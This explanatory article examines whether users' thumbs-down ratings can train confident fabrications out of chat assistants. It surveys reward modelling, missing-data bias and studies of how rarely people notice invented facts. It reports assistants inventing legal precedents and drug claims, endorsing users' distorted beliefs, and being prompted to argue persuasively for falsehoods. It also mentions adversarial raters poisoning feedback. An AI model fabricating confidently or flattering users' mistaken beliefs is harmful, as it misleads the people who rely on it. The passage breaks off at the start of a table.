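# Can thumbs-down ratings train confident fabrications out of AI assistants?

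## How a rating reaches training, and the six conditions it must meet

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude show optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with each answer. Companies store the ratings, and some use them to train later versions of the assistant. OpenAI, for instance, states in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it teaches its models partly through thumbs feedback. Assistants sometimes invent facts and state them as confidently as true ones, and ratings, which users supply for free, might reduce this. If users press thumbs-down when they catch an invention, and training makes answers of that kind less likely, inventions should become rare after enough rounds. This depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail independently of the others.

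### What counts as a confident fabrication

Researchers usually call the fault "hallucination", a word they use loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Kim and colleagues count an answer as confident if its wording does not explicitly express doubt, whatever goes on inside the model.

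In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency NIST prefers the word "confabulation" for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Both definitions cover every kind of confident error, but a confident fabrication is only a false, invented statement that an assistant presents without any sign of doubt.

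Suppose a self-employed man is contesting a tax demand without a lawyer. He asks an assistant for earlier tribunal decisions in his favour, and it invents one, complete with party names, a year, a reference number and a sentence on the judge's ruling. Something similar happened to Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a dispute with the British tax authority over £12,918 of coronavirus support payments. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC*, he drafted his submissions with a chatbot that made up three precedents. The tax authority spotted them in a document he filed the day before the hearing.

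In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked the resulting citations, about 8,000 in all. About 25% were false in the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% in the best GPT-4o release of 2024, but the rate rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or the name and the reference belonged to different cases, so these rates exclude subtler fabrications.

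Four other kinds of answer are easy to confuse with the invented decision. The assistant might have written that it vaguely recalled a helpful decision but was unsure of the name. This is a mistake, but the stated doubt gives the taxpayer a reason to check. It might have cited a real decision that a higher court has since overturned, which is an outdated fact. Or it might have found the right decision and described it correctly but miscounted the deadline for an appeal, which is a reasoning error. *HAD* (2025), a classification of such errors, draws a similar line between fabricated entities, which have no basis in the real world, and errors in recalling or interpreting real facts. Finally, the assistant might have told the taxpayer that the precedents go against him, which is correct but not what he wanted to hear.

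The boundary between fabrications and slips is not perfectly sharp. Liu and colleagues also list real cases cited with a false quotation or a holding the judge never reached. These are fabrications too if the assistant states them flatly, because the quotation or holding is invented. A wrong page number looks more like a slip.

### From the press to the next assistant

After reading his answer, the taxpayer is far more likely to leave it unrated than to rate it. If he does rate it, the company stores the rating with the conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the entire conversation attached to a rating may be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's identity before using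 it. The rating is either up or down and applies to the whole answer. If eleven sentences were sound and the twelfth cited the invented decision, the rating would not identify the twelfth as the problem.

Training on such labels usually requires scores for a very large number of new answers that no user has rated. Developers therefore use human judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes an early example. The developers took 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that ordinary users had given to a chatbot over about three months, and trained a classifier on most of them to predict whether people would call a new response good or bad.

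In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) used an optional heart reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, which about 0.1% of messages received. They assembled a million examples, labelled answers with a heart 1 and counted those without one as negative examples, labelled 0. They then repeated the rare positives until these made up 10% of the data. The 2023 project instead used only the responses that people had rated. Developers have to choose whether to count unrated answers as negative or leave them out.

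Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's scores to adjust the assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Han and colleagues had their model write four candidate answers to each prompt and used the best-scoring one for the update, with a penalty that kept the model from drifting far from its starting point. They ran on the order of 10,000 such steps. User reactions were one of several signals. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the score from the hearts had 0.1 in one version and 0.3 in another. The company then releases the new assistant, users rate its answers, and the process repeats.

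Some methods train the assistant directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, without a separate reward model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two of them, KTO and BCO. Both compute a score for each answer from the assistant's own probabilities and compare it with a reference point. In KTO, the reference point is the average score of other answers in the same batch.

No one in this loop looks up the tribunal decision, so the rating reflects only what the user knew or felt when he pressed the button. Other reward signals may well involve checking answers against known facts.

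### A lone rating and a comparison

The more usual raw material for a reward model is a paid annotator's choice between two answers to the same prompt. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the standard formula. If h(x, A) is the reward model's score for answer A to prompt x, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(h(x, A) − h(x, B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half. Training adjusts h until the formula fits the choices that annotators actually made.

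Only the difference between the two scores matters here, so the effect of anything both answers share, such as a hard question or a depressing subject, cancels out. With a lone rating, the formula is P(thumbs-up) = σ(h(x, A)), which has no second score to cancel these effects. If people in tax disputes are generally in a bad mood and press thumbs-down more often, the reward model will tend to give low scores to answers about tax disputes, even accurate ones.

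An annotator who sees the invented decision next to an answer saying that no such decision is known has an obvious reason to check, and is paid to judge every pair. The taxpayer sees only one answer and can choose whether to rate it. In favour of user ratings, Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not share the preferences of the people who rely on the product.

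Even annotators judge answers differently depending on the rating format. In one test in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored two answers side by side from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the resulting order was inconsistent with the scores the answers had received individually. The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when they see a pair. A reward model trained on ratings of single answers may therefore learn a different standard of quality from one trained on comparisons, not just a noisier version of the same standard.

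### The six conditions

For thumbs-down ratings to train confident fabrications out of an assistant, all of the following have to hold.

1. Users notice the fabrication. The taxpayer has to find out that the decision does not exist, and while he can still rate the answer. The share of fabrications that users recognise as false is the noticing rate.
2. Those who notice press the button, and they do so across all kinds of answers. The probability that a given answer receives any rating is its rating propensity. If people report invented recipes but simply close the window on invented case law, training receives no examples of the latter.
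3. The press records falsehood and not mere displeasure. A thumbs-down on the invented decision has to be distinguishable, at least on average, from a thumbs-down on the correct but unwelcome advice that the taxpayer will lose.
4. The company can correct for the ratings that are missing.
5. A reward model built on the ratings separates true from false. It has to score an invented decision below a genuine one, including decisions that appear nowhere in its training data.
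6. Training on those scores produces correct answers or admissions of ignorance, and not more convincing errors.

The first three conditions interact. Let n be the noticing rate, p the chance that a user who notices a fabrication presses thumbs-down, and d the chance that a user presses it for any other reason. A sound answer then gets a thumbs-down with probability d, and a fabrication gets one with probability np + (1 − n)d, so the gap is n(p − d). Suppose, for illustration, that users notice one fabrication in ten, 5% of those who notice press the button, and 1% of everyone else does. Fabrications then get thumbs-downs 1.4% of the time and sound answers 1.0%, and that gap of 0.4 percentage points is the only information about falsehood in the ratings.

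The calculation assumes that users who don't notice a fabrication press thumbs-down as often as users who get a sound answer. They may press it less often, since the fabrication can be just what they hoped to find, as the invented decision was for the taxpayer. If only 0.5% of them press thumbs-down, the total rate for fabrications falls to 0.95%, and the false answers look slightly better than the true ones.

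The fourth condition concerns missing ratings, and statisticians have long studied the problem of missing data. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing and still draw correct conclusions from the rest. Stef van Buuren's textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* credits Rubin with dividing missing data into three classes, which it illustrates with a weighing scale. If the batteries die, the lost measurements have nothing to do with what was on the scale, and the data are missing completely at random. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface each object stood on, the data are missing at random, because the gaps are due to chance among objects on the same kind of surface. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the data are missing not at random, because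 the gaps depend on the weights the analyst is trying to learn.

Despite the name, ratings that are "missing at random" can be very unevenly spread. Suppose people on laptops rate answers three times as often as people on phones, and the company logs the device. If good and bad answers are equally likely to be rated within each group, the ratings are missing at random and the company can rebalance them. Formally, the requirement is P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X), where R is whether a rating exists, X is everything the analyst can observe, and Y is whether the answer was good.

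Ratings are missing not at random if an answer's quality still affects its chance of being rated after controlling for everything observable. For example, a company might have 10,000 answers on tax law that look alike in every respect it logs, 1,000 of which contain an invented decision. If users rate 2% of the sound answers and 1% of the fabricated ones, the company receives 180 ratings on sound answers and 10 on fabricated ones. Even if every rating is accurate, fabrications make up about 5% of the rated answers but 10% of all answers.

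Developers faced this problem before the current assistants existed. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) reports that most users never answered when asked whether the bot had solved their problem, and that it was unclear whether the missing replies were missing at random. The developers trained a model on the users who did reply and used its predictions to fill in the rest. Company policy can also limit what an analyst sees. Anthropic says that it does not combine a user's feedback with that user's other conversations. This protects privacy but hides how often the same person rates answers, which is one of the main things an analyst would want to adjust for.

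The last two conditions concern what training does with the ratings. A real tribunal decision and an invented one can look the same on the page, so a reward model may have little to go on besides tone, length and layout. Giving the invented decision a lower score also does not determine what the assistant will say instead. OpenAI sorts answers to factual questions into accurate answers, errors and abstentions, in which the assistant does not guess. Which of these can replace a fabrication depends on the fabrication. Kim and colleagues asked a model the same question in many different wordings and found that for some false answers, rewording the question produced the right one, which suggests that the model already had the knowledge. Other false answers stayed wrong however the question was worded. If no tribunal has ever decided in the taxpayer's favour, there is no right citation to recover,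 and the best the new assistant can do is tell him that it knows of none.

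## Whether users notice a confident fabrication

A taxpayer who believes an invented tribunal decision is real has no reason to mark it as false. He may press thumbs-down because the answer is too long or too gloomy, but he would do the same to an accurate answer with those faults. So even if everyone who noticed a fabrication pressed thumbs-down, the share of fabrications rated down for being false could not exceed the share that users noticed.

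Thumbs-down ratings can still work when users rarely notice fabrications. The gap in thumbs-downs between fabrications and sound answers was n(p − d), so halving the noticing rate n halves the gap. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, a company needs about four times as many answers to detect a gap half as large, and a popular assistant produces plenty. But more data doesn't help with a kind of fabrication that nobody catches. If users catch one half of an assistant's fabrications 20% of the time and never catch the other half, the average noticing rate is 10%, but users never give the uncaught half a thumbs-down for being false.

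Ratings alone do not show how often users notice fabrications, because a fabrication that nobody catches looks like any other answer that drew no complaint. Measuring this in a live product would mean fact-checking answers that nobody had flagged. Researchers have mostly used an easier method, showing people answers already known to be right or wrong and asking what they think.

### How well people tell false answers from true ones

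Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave each participant 40 exam or trivia questions, along with a language model's answer and its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. When a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations had more confidence in the correct one 59% to 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models computed internally were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had usable information about their own reliability that did not reach the reader.

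The models in that experiment are now old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), and the sample was modest, but a much larger experiment had a similar result. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day and stand it in direct sunlight. Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5, giving correct answers an average of 3.78 and wrong answers 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a correct answer would outscore a wrong one in about 55% of pairs.

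The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right. Before this, trust in right and wrong answers differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Afterwards, it differed by almost two standard deviations. People evidently mind false answers a great deal, but they hadn't known the answers were false until they were told.

These figures don't measure how often users notice fabrications, and they could overstate or understate it. Asking people how accurate an answer is may prompt them to scrutinize it more than ordinary users ever would. On the other hand, participants were judging answers to someone else's question, with nothing at stake, and Steyvers and colleagues told those who got trivia questions not to look anything up, which a real user can do.

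### Confident wording and the decision to check

People say they often check AI answers. In the survey behind *Alignment Debt* (2025), 84.6% of respondents reported comparing AI output with external sources. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, only 39 said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did. Observed behaviour suggests less checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study in which people hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of any system tested. Participants' satisfaction still remained high.

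The surveys and the observations are compatible if people check occasionally, and it then matters which answers they check. Many users seem to wait for a warning sign. "If something seems off I ask someone about it or search it up", one respondent explains in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported having encountered hallucinations, and more than half of those had recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Another participant had noticed none but added, "I can't rule out being affected". Futurism describes a Reddit user who caught GPT-5 giving false figures for the size of national economies, including more than $2 trillion for Poland, when the true figure was about $979 billion. The user had looked it up only because the numbers seemed far too high, so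 a figure that was wrong by 8% would presumably have gone unnoticed. The user also wondered how many other errors had gone unchecked.

A confident fabrication gives less warning than most errors because it contains no expression of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of stated confidence by having the models open their explanations by saying they were not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Participants believed the answer more with each increase in stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised belief but did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

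Warren and colleagues attached indications of high or low confidence to answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. A high-confidence indication raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77, almost exactly as much as being correct did. This shows an effect on belief, not directly on checking, but one of their eight interviewees said that if the chatbot was very confident, she assumed it had double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot had given them a wrong one.

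Citations should make answers easier to check, but they can also reassure people who never open them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected more than 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by two AI models with web access. For about 800 conversations, they used a language model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They estimated how strongly each type of citation was associated with winning the vote. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29, irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27, and contradicting ones had no significant association. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have had other merits. Still, if voters had regularly opened the links, supporting citations should have had a clearer advantage.

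Finished-looking work may have a similar effect. In an analysis of 9,830 conversations, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) found that fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common when Claude produced something like a document, app or piece of code. Anthropic could see only the conversations, so some users may have tested the result elsewhere.

### What the reader already knows

Readers who are willing to check an answer still need something to check it against. Steyvers and colleagues used exam questions that were hard for people without training in the subject, and participants went along with the model's choice 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's original choice had been right in 39%. Their doubts were still somewhat informative, since about 61% of the answers they overruled were wrong, compared with roughly half of all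 the answers they saw. They had some sense of when to object, which is all a thumbs-down requires, but very little sense of what the right answer was.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that separate knowledge from wording more cleanly. Psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a given answer, true or false.

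The first conversation was always about a question the student felt sure of. Among students who disagreed with the assistant, it persuaded 84% when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. This difference disappeared on the questions students were least sure of. On these questions in the first experiment, the assistant succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Prior knowledge therefore gave some protection, but a wrong assistant still persuaded most of the confident students who disagreed with it.

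The arguments themselves were part of what persuaded students. In a later experiment, all the students had answered a question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and were then given a false answer. A message that only stated the false answer changed 17% of minds, and a conversation changed 42%. These numbers probably overstate how persuasive an assistant is when it invents a court decision, because it isn't trying to deceive in this way. But if the user asks about the decision, the assistant will usually defend it with a fluent explanation.

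### Errors that surface later

Students in these experiments learned to distrust a bad assistant when they promptly found out it was wrong. Jones and colleagues showed some students the correct answer after every conversation. Among them, an assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 67% of students of a falsehood in the fifth, while one that had been wrong in all four persuaded 21%. Among students who got no such feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded 38% and the unreliable one 48%, which was not a significant difference.

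People may sense more than their behaviour shows. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students followed a consistently wrong assistant as readily as a consistently right one. But when asked afterwards how often the assistant had made incorrect statements, they rated the wrong one 4.0 out of 7 and the right one 3.0. A thumbs-down is also an opinion, so it might reflect some of this unease. The unease was not very precise, however, since an assistant that had been wrong half the time also got 4.0.

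Outside a laboratory, users seldom learn right away whether an answer was true. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear and usually have several possible causes, and that some questions never get a decisive answer. A user like Marc Gunnarsson, whose precedents were found to be invented only after he had filed them, could in principle reopen the old conversation and press thumbs-down, but dealing with the filing would be more urgent.

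Late discovery can leave mislabelled answers in the data as well as gaps. A taxpayer who is delighted to find a helpful precedent may press thumbs-up immediately, before learning that the precedent is made up. Unless he comes back to change the rating, the company has a fabrication labelled as a good answer.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) encountered the same obstacle in a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs, or had acted on the assistant's guidance and regretted it. They treat their counts as a lower bound because a user may regret following advice but never return to the conversation to say so. In one group of about 50 cases, users had come to believe distorted accounts of reality, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In many of these cases, the assistant had endorsed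 the user's own suspicions. That is a different fault from inventing facts, but users misled in either way have no reason to complain while they still hold the belief.

### Broken code, a false citation and an invented drug interaction

These obstacles matter more in some subjects than in others, and least in code. If an assistant invents a library function, the program stops with an error when it reaches that line, probably while the conversation is still open. The user needs no special knowledge to see that something is wrong.

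In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 people with programming experience failed to identify 39% of the incorrect ChatGPT answers they judged. Each spent 20 minutes judging answers to real programming questions, some by ChatGPT and some by humans. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, and all of them tried out at least part of one answer. Seven blamed the logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions for their mistakes, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking errors in it, but with only 12 participants, they could easily have missed a real one.

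The 39% covers errors of every kind, so it is a poor estimate for fabrications. In the researchers' own analysis of ChatGPT's answers, 48% of the code errors were faulty logic, 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, and 2% were faulty syntax. Code with faulty logic often runs and returns a wrong result, but that is a reasoning error, not a fabrication. Users probably catch invented functions more often than the overall figure suggests. They would have more trouble catching an invented claim about what a real function does, since the program may still run.

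A specialist who asks for research in her own field and receives a paper that does not exist may know the supposed author's work well enough to be suspicious. She could look up the title in a minute, but she needs a reason to check it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists under about the most favourable conditions possible, with each questioning an AI system about papers he or she had written. The scientists readily found incorrect or incomplete answers. One rejected a fluent definition of a diffractive optic because it named reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but not diffraction, the principle on which such an optic works. A lay reader could easily have missed the omission. But the scientists tended to overlook problems including subtle fabrications and citation errors until the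 researchers gave them a checklist of error types.

The patient is in the worst position to notice a fabrication. Suppose she asks whether her new tablets are safe with a supplement she takes, and the assistant invents a dangerous interaction. She stops taking the supplement and nothing happens, as she would expect if the warning were true, so she can never discover the error from experience. If the assistant instead invents a reassurance, she may fall ill, but perhaps weeks later and with many other possible causes. She is most likely to find out if a pharmacist or doctor happens to hear what the assistant told her.

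The drug question in the experiment by Warren and colleagues comes close to this case. The false answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one, and a maximum of 7,400 mg a day instead of 2,400. Participants were somewhat more sceptical of medical answers than of the others, whether or not the answers were correct. Among those who saw a confidence indication, the effect of being correct did not differ significantly between topics. Such general caution also lowers the ratings of accurate medical answers, so it doesn't help separate them from false ones. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that participants could not tell AI answers from doctors' answers, and rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

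### Errors that expose themselves, and experts among the users

A defender of user ratings could reply that the patient is not typical. Users can spot some fabrications from an error message, a dead link or an absurd number. An assistant with millions of users will also have some programmers, lawyers and pharmacists, whose ratings could improve the answers everyone else gets.

The first part of this reply is sound but limited. Imagine 100 fabrications, of which 40 are self-exposing and 60 are not. Users catch half of the first group and 2% of the second, or about 21 in total. If training on the ratings removed all 40 self-exposing fabrications, the assistant would fabricate 40% less, but users would catch only about 1 fabrication instead of 21, a drop of roughly 94%. A company that measured progress by thumbs-downs would conclude that it had almost solved the problem, and it would have very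 few caught fabrications to use in the next round of training, even if the remaining ones were no harder to spot than before.

Experts help most with questions that many people ask. If thousands of users ask about the same common drug and receive the same false answer, a few pharmacists among them may be enough to flag it. An invented tribunal decision that suits one man's tax dispute may appear in only one conversation. Experts' ratings of other answers help him only if the reward model generalizes from them to a case that no expert has seen. Experts are also laypeople most of the time. Jones and colleagues observe that people mostly consult these systems about things they don't already know, so a tax lawyer is more likely to ask about her medication than about tax tribunals.

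The person who notices a fabrication may not be a user of the assistant. In Gunnarsson's case, the tax authority noticed. It had good reason to look up his precedents and the expertise to do so, but it was reading his submission, not his conversation with the chatbot, so it could not rate the chatbot's answer.

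## Who presses the button, on which answers, and for what reasons

A user who catches a fabrication can correct the assistant in his next message, look for the answer somewhere else or close the window instead of pressing thumbs-down. Pressing the button mostly benefits other people, and published figures suggest that few users do it.

### How often people rate answers

Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of messages on Meta AI received a heart, which users had to hold a finger on the message to leave. Thumbs buttons are easier to reach, but people rarely use those either. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

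Users of some specialised tools leave ratings more often. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), readers voted on 690 of 27,587 AI-written comments on research papers, or 2.5%. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), students learning English rated about 3% of the automated grammar comments they viewed. The highest rate, about 8%, comes from *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), which describes a tool that answers research questions with cited reports. Visitors asked 30,200 questions and left 2,433 thumbs ratings. The reports averaged about 2,400 words, so a single rating covered many claims.

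*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) gives a range of 0.5% to 5% for production systems in general. Both authors work at Cisco, and their source is a 2025 disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, so the range is the company's own account, not an independent survey. Three of the five figures above fall within that range.

The Google logs suggest that people don't reliably press the button when an answer lets them down, which makes the low rates a bigger problem. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each message that a developer sent in response to an answer. About 7% of all turns were negative, including "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", and 1% were positive. Roughly 2,900 answers therefore drew an evident reaction, but only 32 of them also had a rating. The mood labels matched human judgement in only 75% of the cases checked,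 and some of the negative messages were probably routine corrections, but these errors are far too small to explain why only about one in ninety of these answers had a rating. Programmers are also the users who can most easily tell that an answer has failed, yet even they usually told the assistant and didn't press the button.

### Who rates, and which answers they rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to have used the thumbs. Of the 78 who reported giving no feedback, 35% said they hadn't known about the option, which was the most common reason. More than half of those who had used the thumbs said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. This is hard to reconcile with rates of around 1% in product logs, even allowing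 for several answers per visit. Respondents may have been unusually keen, since the researchers recruited them through social media, forums for AI enthusiasts and a paid survey site, or they may have overestimated how often they rate answers.

A small group can supply most of the ratings. In the grammar tool, 259 students gave 588 ratings, and the 71 who rated more than once gave 400 of them. If a company counts every rating equally, it learns mostly from its most frequent raters, who may not be the people best able to spot a false answer.

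Some kinds of answer also attract more ratings than others. Han and colleagues observed that hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, a list that does not include legal research. They also observed that people often used a heart to end a conversation on a warm note. Thumbs-downs may cluster elsewhere, but there is some evidence that people don't consider them the right tool for serious problems. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) asked 13 eBay users to imagine a problem with an AI feature and report it through a prototype. Participants with an unhelpful or irrelevant answer went straight to the thumbs, but some of those with a potentially harmful answer skipped them and looked for a reporting option or customer support.

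Thirteen people acting out a scenario provide only weak evidence. Still, a patient who discovers that an assistant invented a drug interaction may well find a thumbs-down too trivial a response. She would then complain to the support desk and leave the answer unrated.

### Chosen songs and random songs

To measure how far voluntary ratings mislead, researchers need a second set of ratings from the same people, on items that those people did not select. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, were able to do this with LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and the service used these ratings to decide what to play. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners joined the study, and most of the analysis covers 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten of the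 study's songs.

The researchers first asked listeners how often they rated songs they loved, hated or felt neutral about. The share who answered "very often" was 94% for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Asked directly, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

Each listener then received 30-second clips of ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 and rated the songs. The researchers compared these ratings with the same listeners' ratings of songs from the pool during ordinary use. Four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), which reanalyses the data, reports that ratings of songs listeners had chosen to rate pile up at one star and five stars, with little in between. For random songs, one star is the most common rating, and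 each further star is rarer than the last.

Ratings were lower in the study because the selection of songs had changed, not because listeners had become harsher. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both in ordinary use and in the study, and the two ratings agreed well.

The random ratings also allowed the researchers to calculate the rating propensity for each level of opinion. The formula is

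P(rated | opinion is v stars) = P(rated, and opinion is v stars) / P(opinion is v stars).

The propensity for v stars is the chance that a listener has rated a song they would give v stars. It equals the share of all songs that listeners rated v stars, divided by the share they would give v stars if they rated every song. Ordinary ratings provide the first share, but only the random sample provides the second. Using 400 listeners, the researchers estimated propensities of 1.4%, 1.1%, 2.7%, 6.3% and 22.5% for one to five stars. Listeners were therefore about twenty times as likely to have rated a song they would give five stars as one they would give two. Because the propensity depends on the opinion itself, the ratings appear to be missing not at random.

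Most listeners said they rated hated songs very often, yet those songs had a very low propensity, probably because listeners seldom heard them. Their earlier ratings had steered the station towards music they liked, so the propensities reflect both what people chose to rate and what the service played them. Similarly, a lawyer who has caught an assistant inventing cases may stop asking it about case law, and the company then loses one of the few people who would have flagged the next invention.

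The last part of the study tested how much the selection hurt predictions. The researchers trained a model on about 218,000 ordinary ratings and had it predict 50,000 ratings of random songs. When the model treated the missing ratings as missing at random, its predictions were off by 1.21 stars on average. With the estimated propensities built in, the error fell to 0.71. Making the uncorrected model more complex improved its fit to the ordinary ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs. A company that had only ordinary ratings would have seen just the improvement. The correction also depended on having the random sample. When the model had to learn the propensities during training, it still beat the uncorrected version, but its error was well above 0.71.

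Online ratings of films and other products are often lopsided too. In *Recommender Systems* (2011), Marlin and colleagues show that ratings on Netflix and two other film services skew high, and that about 90% of YouTube ratings were the maximum. They then imagine a site where people rate only what they consider worth five stars. A model trained on those ratings would predict five stars for everything. It would also score perfectly on held-out ratings, even if every unrated item deserved one star.

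They expect the form of the bias to depend on what people gain by rating. LaunchCast listeners had no other way to influence the music, which gave them a reason to rate songs at both extremes. A chat user who wants a better answer can ask for one. We can therefore infer little about assistants from the LaunchCast percentages, and even the direction of the bias is unclear. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave feedback, but most published ratings are thumbs-up: 59% in the paper-review tool, about 80% in a large sample from Claude.ai, 85% in Ai2 Scholar QA and 92% in the grammar tool.

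These shares do not refute the assumption, because different rating habits can produce the same share. For example, 80% of ratings would be thumbs-up if 95% of all answers satisfied the user and dissatisfied users rated nearly five times as often as satisfied ones. The share would also be 80% if only 60% of answers satisfied the user and satisfied users rated almost three times as often as dissatisfied ones.

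### What a thumbs-down can record

If the taxpayer does press thumbs-down under the answer with the invented tribunal decision, he may have discovered that the decision does not exist. But he would press the same button if the assistant had refused to draft his statement, been condescending or taken too long to reply. He might also press it to amuse himself, or because the assistant correctly told him that his case was weak.

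A user who presses thumbs-down may not be rating the answer. Frik and colleagues found that participants disagreed about whether a thumb icon below AI-generated content referred to that content or to the whole feature.

In studies of the reasons for negative ratings, falsehood is one complaint among several. In the paper-review tool, 71% of the downvoted comments were false positives, nitpicks or unreasonable requests for detail. Of these, only the false positives involve a false claim, since they report a problem the paper does not have. In 383 neutral or negative written comments on Ai2 Scholar QA, the most frequent complaint was that the answer needed more detail. Incorrect or missing references came second, but a missing reference is an omission, not a fabrication. When Cooper and Zafiroglu asked respondents who had left written feedback what kind was most useful, technical faults and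 the speed and quality of responses were more prominent than hallucinations.

Users sometimes penalise an assistant for behaving properly. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart after a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only marginally. Nam and colleagues point out that a user might be frustrated by a correct answer he doesn't understand, or happy with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

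Even so, a thumbs-down evidently reflects real dissatisfaction. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-downs a new user gave on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. Ratings are therefore useful to a company that wants to keep its users, but it is hard to tell from them what the users were dissatisfied with.

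In some settings, it is fairly clear why users press the button. Students using the grammar tool gave 45 dislikes, 22 of them with a written reason, and 20 of those reasons said that the comment was wrong. A grammar comment is short and makes one claim about a sentence the student wrote, so there is little else to dislike. An assistant's twelve-sentence answer on tax law gives the user many more grounds for complaint.

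Ratings can also be dishonest, and hostile raters can use them to plant falsehoods in a model. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial" but don't say how often. Morandi and Viswanathan test their method on simulated ratings and assume that all raters are honest.

The table below combines these motives using invented numbers. Of 100,000 answers, 5,000 contain a fabrication, and users notice 10% of the fabrications.

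| Kind of answer (all figures invented) | Answers | Chance of a thumbs-down | Thumbs-downs |
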